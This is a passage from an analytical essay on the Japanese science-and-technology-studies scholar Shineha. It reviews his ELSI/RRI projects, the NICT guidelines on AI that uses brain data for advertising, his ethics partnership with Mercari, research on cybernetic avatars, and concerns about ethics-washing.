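Critics use "ELSIfication" to describe research on ethical and social issues that merely legitimizes technology. The project also studied its own team. Sho Morishita, a young researcher on the project, began an "ethnography of RRI" to record how humanities scholars become "ELSI/RRI researchers" and what they lose in the process. The work with molecular roboticists suggested that these scholars need to feel they are using their expertise fully, and that their presence can matter even when they find the work unsatisfying. Shineha admits that his younger colleagues found it harder to enter unfamiliar fields than he had expected, and he thinks they need more chances to fail safely. He lists six who went on to new posts.

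It is less clear whether the project produced the model it promised. Shineha writes that manuals on the methods are in strong demand but are still to be published. RISTEX's evaluators rated the results of his second project as good in May 2024 and noted that many other projects had used it as a reference. But they still wanted to see the structure of the model, backed by evidence. They asked whether a team working on five fields could have covered any of them thoroughly, and they saw limits in relying on what people say in surveys and dialogues. Probably their most serious criticism, for a project meant to give other people a method, was that its flexible management depended heavily on the abilities and experience of Shineha and his colleagues.

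### Responsible governance and the making of rules

While reviewing past controversies for the first project, Shineha found that scientists, officials, journalists and even ELSI researchers had no shared, systematic overview of the subject. He wrote one, *責任ある科学技術ガバナンス概論* (2020), whose title means roughly "An Introduction to Responsible Governance of Science and Technology". In his interview with Osaka University, he says that designing how a society decides about new research requires understanding how people see science and its institutions, imagining how new knowledge will interact with society, and identifying the issues that could follow. People then have to discuss these issues widely, and the decision process has to take their different framings into account.

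Shineha's projects have done a good deal on every part except the last, because ministries, companies and scientific societies make the decisions and a research team can only offer them material. Molecular robotics went further than most fields because the scientists who took part in the discussions could also adopt the principles.

Shineha also emphasized rules when he told Osaka University that innovation needs breakthroughs, new values and rule-making together. The claim is too strong as history, since many technologies have spread before anyone wrote rules for them, but it works better as advice. Japan's health ministry approved GM crops for sale under existing procedures, but few people had explained convincingly why anyone should want them, and the public remained uneasy for years.

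Shineha has also tried to bring more people into this work. In 2022 he edited a special issue of a Japanese science policy journal. His introduction, *The Present and Future of Studies and Practices* (Shineha, 2022), presents seven articles, including some by working scientists and engineers and some reporting joint research with companies. He saw in them "the budding of a new movement". For students, he and Kōichi Mikami prepared an introductory textbook on science, technology and society, due out in March 2024. He then edited *ELSI入門* ("Introduction to ELSI", 2025) with Amelia Katirai and Yusuke Shikano.

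Shikano (鹿野) has developed a Japanese version of the Moral-IT Deck, a set of cards that helps people discuss a technology's effects and the views of those involved. Universities and companies use it in teaching and training. The cards cannot replace an experienced organiser, but people can use them without one, which partly addresses the evaluators' concern about individual skill.

### ELSI, RRI and the room for criticism

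The 2025 textbook has ELSI in its title, although Shineha has spent years promoting RRI. This reflects Japanese policy. The government's white paper on science used the term ELSI in 2004, and its five-year science plans have included it since 2006. A revised law that took effect in April 2021 brought the humanities and social sciences within the scope of national science policy. RRI has had no comparable place in Japan. In the European Union, it was a basic concept in a core part of the Horizon 2020 research programme, as Shineha notes in *RRIの新展開のための理論的・実践的研究*, a report on another of his projects. The RISTEX programme behind his second project has ELSI in its Japanese name, although its English name is "Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility".

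ELSI was probably easier to adopt because Japanese policy documents treat it as a set of problems to solve so that society can benefit from new technology, and a ministry can pay scholars to solve them. Under RRI, scientists and officials are supposed to let other people influence what they research. Critics within Japanese STS worry that the government's version of ELSI leaves scholars to deal with "additional" matters and excuses scientists from caring about them.

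UKRI's description of a British grant for joint work with Japan, *Developing 'Alternative Practices' for Responsible Research and Innovation*, warns that RRI itself could become "a narrowly defined requirement". In the talk *Responsible research and innovation as long term collaboration*, STS researchers from the two countries reported that ELSI had been productive for their work on AI in Japan but could constrain work on synthetic biology in Britain. They recommended collaborations that grow slowly and informally and share responsibility across disciplines.

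*The soba restaurant and the oyster bar*, by Szymanski, Shineha and colleagues, describes the settings where they had met scientists and engineers, including workshops, conference panels, a public event and an art performance. Scientists and engineers controlled many of these occasions and had already decided what role the social scientists would play. The social scientists found it hard to challenge established habits even at events they designed themselves. The frankest and most critical conversations often took place on the margins of these events, as at the two restaurants in the title.

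The method's last step is an organised discussion, but if scientists speak most openly over dinner, the official record of an assessment will miss some of what they think, and a funder will have trouble evaluating it. The farmers and patients whom RRI is supposed to include are also rarely at these dinners.

The full version of the restaurant paper came out in 2025, and EASTS, a journal of East Asian science and technology studies, lists it alongside the paper on histories of responsibility. In *Welcome toトピアTopia!*, the introduction to the journal's special issue on RRI in Britain and Japan, the collaborators favour "alternative practices" that people adapt to their own circumstances over "best practices" exported from elsewhere. They also describe the pressure on STS researchers to do "rote service work" when funders require RRI. The preference for local adaptation is in some tension with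 Shineha's second project, which seeks a general model. A model that leaves plenty to local judgement might satisfy both, but it would still depend on the skill of whoever uses it.

Timing is a further difficulty. By Shineha's account, the work on molecular robotics began at an earlier stage of research than Britain's roadmap for synthetic biology, and scientists could still change their plans, but the public had almost nothing to react to. With genome-edited food, people could respond to actual products, but by then companies had invested and regulators had made their main decisions. Experts also become more reluctant to join a discussion as its subject becomes more topical and controversial. Shineha had expected this to be a serious obstacle in the second project, but it was smaller than he feared because researchers in most of the fields already trusted him. He still found it hard to involve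 experts in discussions of the most disputed subjects.

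## Work on AI, brain data and avatars

Shineha chaired the committee that wrote the *Guidelines for Developing and Utilizing AI Technology that Uses Brain Data*, which the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research body, published in January 2024. NICT's neuroscience centre, CiNet, developed the technology. In molecular robotics, by contrast, Shineha's team advised the scientists who wrote the rules.

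The Japanese government had commercial aims for AI that estimates what people perceive from brain data. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *脳情報から知覚情報を推定するAI技術* (2022) describes a project with a budget of 90 million yen for the 2021 financial year. The ministry estimated that the market for such AI would grow from 28 billion yen in 2022 to 1.1 trillion yen in 2030. Companies could not easily collect brain scans themselves, so NICT would keep the raw data and supply them with models built from it. Shineha's group was to examine the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI), with guidelines for business in mind. It had 11 researchers, three businesspeople and one member from a related organisation, with no seat reserved for consumers.

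### From a brain scan to an advertisement

The technique is called brain-mediated transfer learning. Suppose a drinks company has made two versions of an advertising video and wants to know which one more people will watch to the end.

Researchers first scan volunteers while they watch other videos, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity across the brain. They expect to need about 50 to 100 Japanese people of various ages and genders. They use the recordings to train an encoding model, which learns what brain activity tends to accompany particular features of a video. They then train a decoding model, which infers from brain activity what people perceive, such as "green grass" or "human voices", or how they respond, such as how often they click on an advertisement. The response data can come from a different group of people who were not scanned.

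The encoding model predicts the activity that the new advertisement would produce in each volunteer's brain, so nobody has to watch it in a scanner. The decoding model turns that prediction into an estimate of what viewers will notice and how many will keep watching. Averaging the results across volunteers gives a forecast for a wider audience. The company repeats this with the second version and chooses between them.

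An ordinary AI system could make the forecast directly from the video. The ministry justifies the intermediate step by arguing that conventional AI is poor at estimating how things feel to people. To make the models useful beyond advertising, the project also recorded 800 hours of everyday sights and sounds by having 50 people wear head-mounted cameras and microphones for 16 hours each.

There is little evidence that using brain data improves commercial results. NICT cites a food company that used the AI in making television shopping programmes and raised its rate of incoming calls by 27.6%. The figure comes from NTT Data, which had an employee on Shineha's committee and whose consulting affiliate ran the committee's office. The figure alone doesn't show that using brain data worked better than a simpler system would have. As of January 2024, the technology could not estimate a person's brain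 state in real time or decipher beliefs, and personal services in education or health care were only a future possibility.

### The eight guidelines

The first guideline is about consent. Before scanning volunteers, researchers should explain how they will process the data, who will use it and for what purpose. The committee accepts "broad consent", in which a person agrees to a range of later uses within stated limits. It worries most about companies linking brain data to personal traits, for example to advertise gambling to people with addictive tendencies or loans to people short of money.

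The second calls for monitoring from data collection until after commercial use, with evaluation by an outside ethics committee or similar group. It also calls for anyone who discovers misuse to disclose it quickly.

The third and fourth guidelines concern groups of people. Comparing brains by sex, race or illness can create stigma when the public hears a crude version of the results, such as a claim that disabled people's brains cannot recognise a human face. The third guideline therefore advises companies to consult specialists in ELSI and privacy. The fourth covers stereotypes, using kitchen and cleaning tools as an example. If a company tests its designs only on models of women's brains, it may unintentionally produce advertisements that present housework as women's work and tools that men find hard to use. If a problem arises, the company should reveal whose brains it modelled.

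The fifth guideline protects people whose brains respond unusually strongly to certain things. Under this guideline, companies should not use the technology to intensify an addict's cravings, or aim products at people with eating disorders. It is the most concrete of the eight guidelines because it describes conduct that an outsider could recognise and object to.

The sixth covers unconscious influence, which is much harder to pin down. People may believe they are choosing freely when an advertisement has shaped their preferences without their noticing. The committee concedes that ordinary advertising raises a similar problem, but thinks brain data could make the effect stronger. It recommends outside ethical review for any attempt to find or use stimuli that change people's values in this way, though a company would still have to decide when a changed preference, such as for a soft drink,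 counts as a change in values. The committee also rules out using the technology to incite action against democracy or human rights.

Under the seventh guideline, on transparency, companies should explain the technology's accuracy and limits, since the words "based on brain data analysis" could make a poor service seem credible. The committee strongly recommends that companies disclose on their websites that they use the technology. This would inform business customers and journalists, but few people who see a drinks advertisement read the maker's website.

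The eighth concerns access, because services that use these models would cost several times more than those using simple AI. This matters little for advertising, but if the technology later helps to prevent cognitive decline or treat trauma, poorer people could miss out. The committee wants government and business to plan for this together, for instance through welfare policy.

### Why deletion is hard, and what the committee left out

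Volunteers cannot easily withdraw. Developers replace names with codes and then train a model on many people's data together, so no part of the finished model corresponds to one person. To remove someone's influence, they would have to rebuild the model without that person's data, which NICT describes as difficult. The committee therefore recommends telling volunteers in advance that, in principle, they cannot have their data deleted after providing it.

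This is honest, but it conflates deleting the original scans, which remain in NICT's storage, with removing their influence on a trained model. Some versions of the technology keep a separate model for each volunteer and average the predictions. Developers could presumably drop one volunteer's model from that average, although any later model trained on the old predictions would still carry some of that person's influence. The committee also reassures volunteers that nobody can identify them from the model, yet its second guideline includes instructions for what to do if someone does so by reverse engineering.

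The committee deliberately left general AI ethics out of the guidelines, because Japan and other countries already had guidelines for AI and the advertising industry had its own voluntary codes. Covering only problems specific to brain data kept the document short enough for a business to use. In practice, the two kinds of problem overlap. A model trained only on women, for example, is both a brain-data problem and an ordinary case of biased data. Companies also have to consult several documents to learn everything others expect of them. The guidelines have no legal force, so companies can ignore them.

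### The evidence behind the guidelines

In the talk abstract *For the Governance of Responsible Innovation of Brain-Data Technology*, Shineha explains that the guidelines drew on a literature review and a survey comparing the public with neuroscientists.

*A comparative review on neuroethical issues in neuroscientific and neuroethical journals* (Ishida, Nishitsutsumi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether philosophers and neuroscientists worry about the same issues. Shineha designed and supervised the study. The team collected 614 articles from two neuroethics journals and 82 articles on ethics from three leading neuroscience journals, up to May 2022. They read each article, grouped the articles by issue, settled disagreements by discussion, and compared the two lists of issues.

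The lists largely matched. Philosophers wrote more about free will, personal identity and the use of drugs or devices to make people morally better. Scientists paid more attention to animal experiments, data sharing, the lack of diversity among researchers, and practical ways of building ethics into a project. Neither group had thoroughly discussed what should happen to brain data after it is collected, including how to delete it. Ishida and colleagues called for more work on this, and the guidelines addressed it four months later.

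The team did not count how many articles dealt with each issue, so a topic could appear on both lists even if few articles on one side discussed it. Of the 82 scientific articles, 65 came from a single journal, *Neuron*. The review is more useful as a checklist of issues for a drafting committee than as a measure of how far the two professions agree.

*A comparative analysis of attitudes toward neuroscience*, published by Shineha, Ishida and colleagues in June 2026, reports a survey of 2,000 members of the public and 108 neuroscientists conducted in July and August 2022. The public sample was recruited through the same online panel company as in the food survey. Among the public, 64.0% viewed the use of brain information positively and 4.3% negatively. Earlier research had found that the strongest opponents of GM food tended to overrate their own knowledge, but this survey found no such link.

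The public's two most common questions were how the technology works and what medicine might do with it, and neuroscientists most wanted to explain these same two subjects. This is a closer match than Shineha had found for regenerative medicine. The two groups differed on the conditions for social acceptance. The public most often chose the seriousness of possible risks and accidents (33.4%), which only 19.4% of neuroscientists chose. Neuroscientists most often chose scientific validity (51.9%).

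Both the public and neuroscientists wanted ethical guidelines to cover data management, privacy, responsibility for accidents and "psychological continuity", which roughly means that a person should remain the same person after a technology has acted on their brain. More than 80% of the public rated each of these as important. Neuroscientists gave more weight than the public did to stigma and fair access.

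The guidelines reflect the concerns in the specialists' answers fairly well. Stigma and access each have a guideline, and the first two guidelines both deal with data management and privacy. But none of the eight covers psychological continuity or liability for accidents. Leaving out psychological continuity is understandable, since a model that predicts reactions to a video does not directly alter anyone's brain. It is harder to explain why liability is missing, given how often the public has raised it in Shineha's surveys.

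The answers on commercial use are even more awkward for a document whose stated purpose is to promote it. When asked whether society would come to accept various uses of brain information, 78.7% of the public thought medical use acceptable, and 63.2% said the same of uses such as crime prevention. Only about 27% thought commercial use acceptable, while 29.9% thought it unacceptable and 42.8% were undecided. Shineha and colleagues suggest that the blunt phrase "commercial use" may have put people off. That may be so, but choosing between advertisements is clearly a commercial use, and a softer phrase might have hidden this from respondents.

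The neuroscientists volunteered through professional societies and CiNet itself, and 71.3% of them did basic research, so their answers are a poor guide to what people at companies or hospital doctors think. Shinji Nishimoto, who co-authored the survey, helped invent brain-mediated transfer learning.

### AI ethics inside a company

Companies need people and procedures to put any guidelines into practice. Shineha saw this through the Osaka University ELSI Center's partnership with Mercari, which runs Japan's largest flea-market app. The center's *新たな価値を生みだす mercari R4Dの挑戦* (2022) dates the joint research with mercari R4D, the company's research arm, from September 2020. Shikano, Higo and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Research on ELSI and RRI*, date the practical project from 2021.

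They describe three pieces of work. One improved Mercari's ethical review of its own research. Another assessed products that use AI and strengthened how the company governs them. The third tested whether members of the public could usefully take part in assessing quantum technology long before most people would encounter it. Shota Nagayama, who later joined Shineha in the KEIO-RRI Center, was among the co-authors.

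As well as advising on ethics, the centre's staff helped to draft mercari R4D's research ethics guidelines and trained its employees, according to Mizumachi. Mari Inoue, who joined mercari R4D in October 2021 to work on the partnership, lists interviews, focus groups, workshops, philosophical dialogue and direct observation of people at work among the partnership's methods.

*The Role of Humanities and Social Sciences Researchers in Industry-Academia Joint Research* (Shikano, Higo and colleagues, 2024) uses the partnership as a case study of what such scholars contribute to a company and how they can do so effectively. It treats them as joint producers of knowledge and of the "societal technology" that Kishimoto, the centre's director, calls for. This is close to the "post-ELSI" role that Shineha advocates. Inoue and others from the partnership co-authored both papers, so both accounts come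 from people with a stake in its success. The most persuasive outside evidence would be a product that Mercari changed or dropped because of an assessment.

Shineha was one of 11 authors on each paper, and neither the first nor the last, so the partnership is better evidence of the centre's approach than of his own views. The title of a phase that began in April 2023 ends with a slogan meaning "no innovation without dealing with ELSI" (Osaka University ELSI Center, 2024). In July 2025, three months after he moved to Keio, the centre and Mercari opened a joint laboratory. Kinoshita (2025), who handles outreach for mercari R4D, writes that the laboratory will study how "all forms of value" circulate in society.

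### Cybernetic avatars

A cybernetic avatar is a robot or virtual body that a person operates remotely. The term also covers technologies that extend what people can do or perceive. The Japanese government funds research on cybernetic avatars through its Moonshot programme, partly in the hope that disabled and elderly people could use them to work and socialise. *Exploring the ethical, legal, and social implications of cybernetic avatars* (Shineha, 2026) reviews the problems these avatars might raise.

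Little research existed on the avatars themselves, so he drew on research into social robots, virtual reality, online worlds and exoskeletons, which are powered frames worn on the body. He collected no new data. Unlike the neuroethics review, the paper gives no search terms or rules for choosing the literature, and he calls it "only an interim report".

Each field raises different concerns. Research on social robots deals with machines that feign emotion, users who become too attached to them, and the loss of human contact in care. Online worlds involve harassment, stolen identities, intellectual property disputes, and the question of whether an attack on a virtual body should be a crime. With exoskeletons, users may depend on a device whose maker goes bankrupt or leaves the market. Shineha's final list also includes privacy, manipulation, military use, unequal access, accountability and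 gaps in the law. He does not rank the issues by likelihood or severity, so designers and regulators have to work out which to deal with first.

At the DAWN café in Tokyo, staff serve customers through a remotely operated avatar robot called OriHime. The STS scholar Arisa Ema found that some customers made offensive remarks because they thought nobody was inside. Research on autonomous robots or online worlds would probably not reveal this harm, because an autonomous robot has no operator to insult and people in online worlds generally know that someone is behind an avatar. A café could reduce the problem by telling customers who is serving them, although some operators might prefer to stay anonymous.

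The borrowed literature also helps less than direct study with employment law. When an operator serves customers in another country from home, it may be unclear which country's labour law applies. Shineha points to workplace guidelines for avatar robots that a Japanese project published in 2024 to address such questions. The government also envisions many people operating many avatars together. If a robot with several operators injured someone, a court would have to decide which of them was responsible. Shineha's review identifies accountability as an issue but does not work through a case like this.

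### Voluntary rules and "ethics-washing"

Shineha has said little about AI in general. He told Osaka University that it is "without a doubt" among the most prominent technologies of recent years, and that AI handling information from the brain needs even more ethical care than ordinary AI. He has made no known public statements on generative AI, AI legislation or the loss of human control over AI. His committee mentioned generative AI only briefly. It said that researchers had begun to combine it with brain data to reconstruct images people had seen, and that this would need attention later.

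Shineha's work on brain data shows a readiness to use voluntary rules, which critics warn can lead to "ethics-washing", or adopting ethical principles to look responsible while avoiding binding regulation. In the subtitle of *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), James Wright raises this possibility as a question about "Society 5.0", the government's name for a future society built on data, AI and robots. He traces national AI ethics from 2014 to 2023 through official documents and interviews with three experts who had served on the committees that wrote the principles. The article came out two months before the brain-data guidelines and cites none of Shineha's work, but one can fairly ask the same question about the guidelines.

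The guidelines have several weaknesses. The institute that developed the technology also sponsored them, and the main aim was to increase its use. Four of the five outside evaluators in the project's last year worked for companies. The committee encourages businesses to monitor harmful effects and share what they find, but it gives nobody the power to investigate or punish those businesses.

Still, a document meant only for show would probably have been vaguer. This one says that volunteers may be unable to withdraw their data, describes how a company could exploit addicts, and states openly that its purpose is to promote the technology. Voluntary rules can also adapt quickly while a technology is changing. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* describes a national strategy that combines them with binding changes to the laws of particular sectors.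 Japan's privacy law already requires consent for collecting sensitive information such as medical history. That protects the volunteers in the scanner far better than it protects people who later see the advertisement, who have supplied no data and may never learn that a model of someone else's brain was used to help choose it.

NICT could give the guidelines more force without waiting for a new law. Companies depend on it for the models, so it could refuse access to any company that would not accept outside review or disclose its use of brain data. The guidelines leave contracts to the parties, so NICT would have to write those conditions into the contracts itself.
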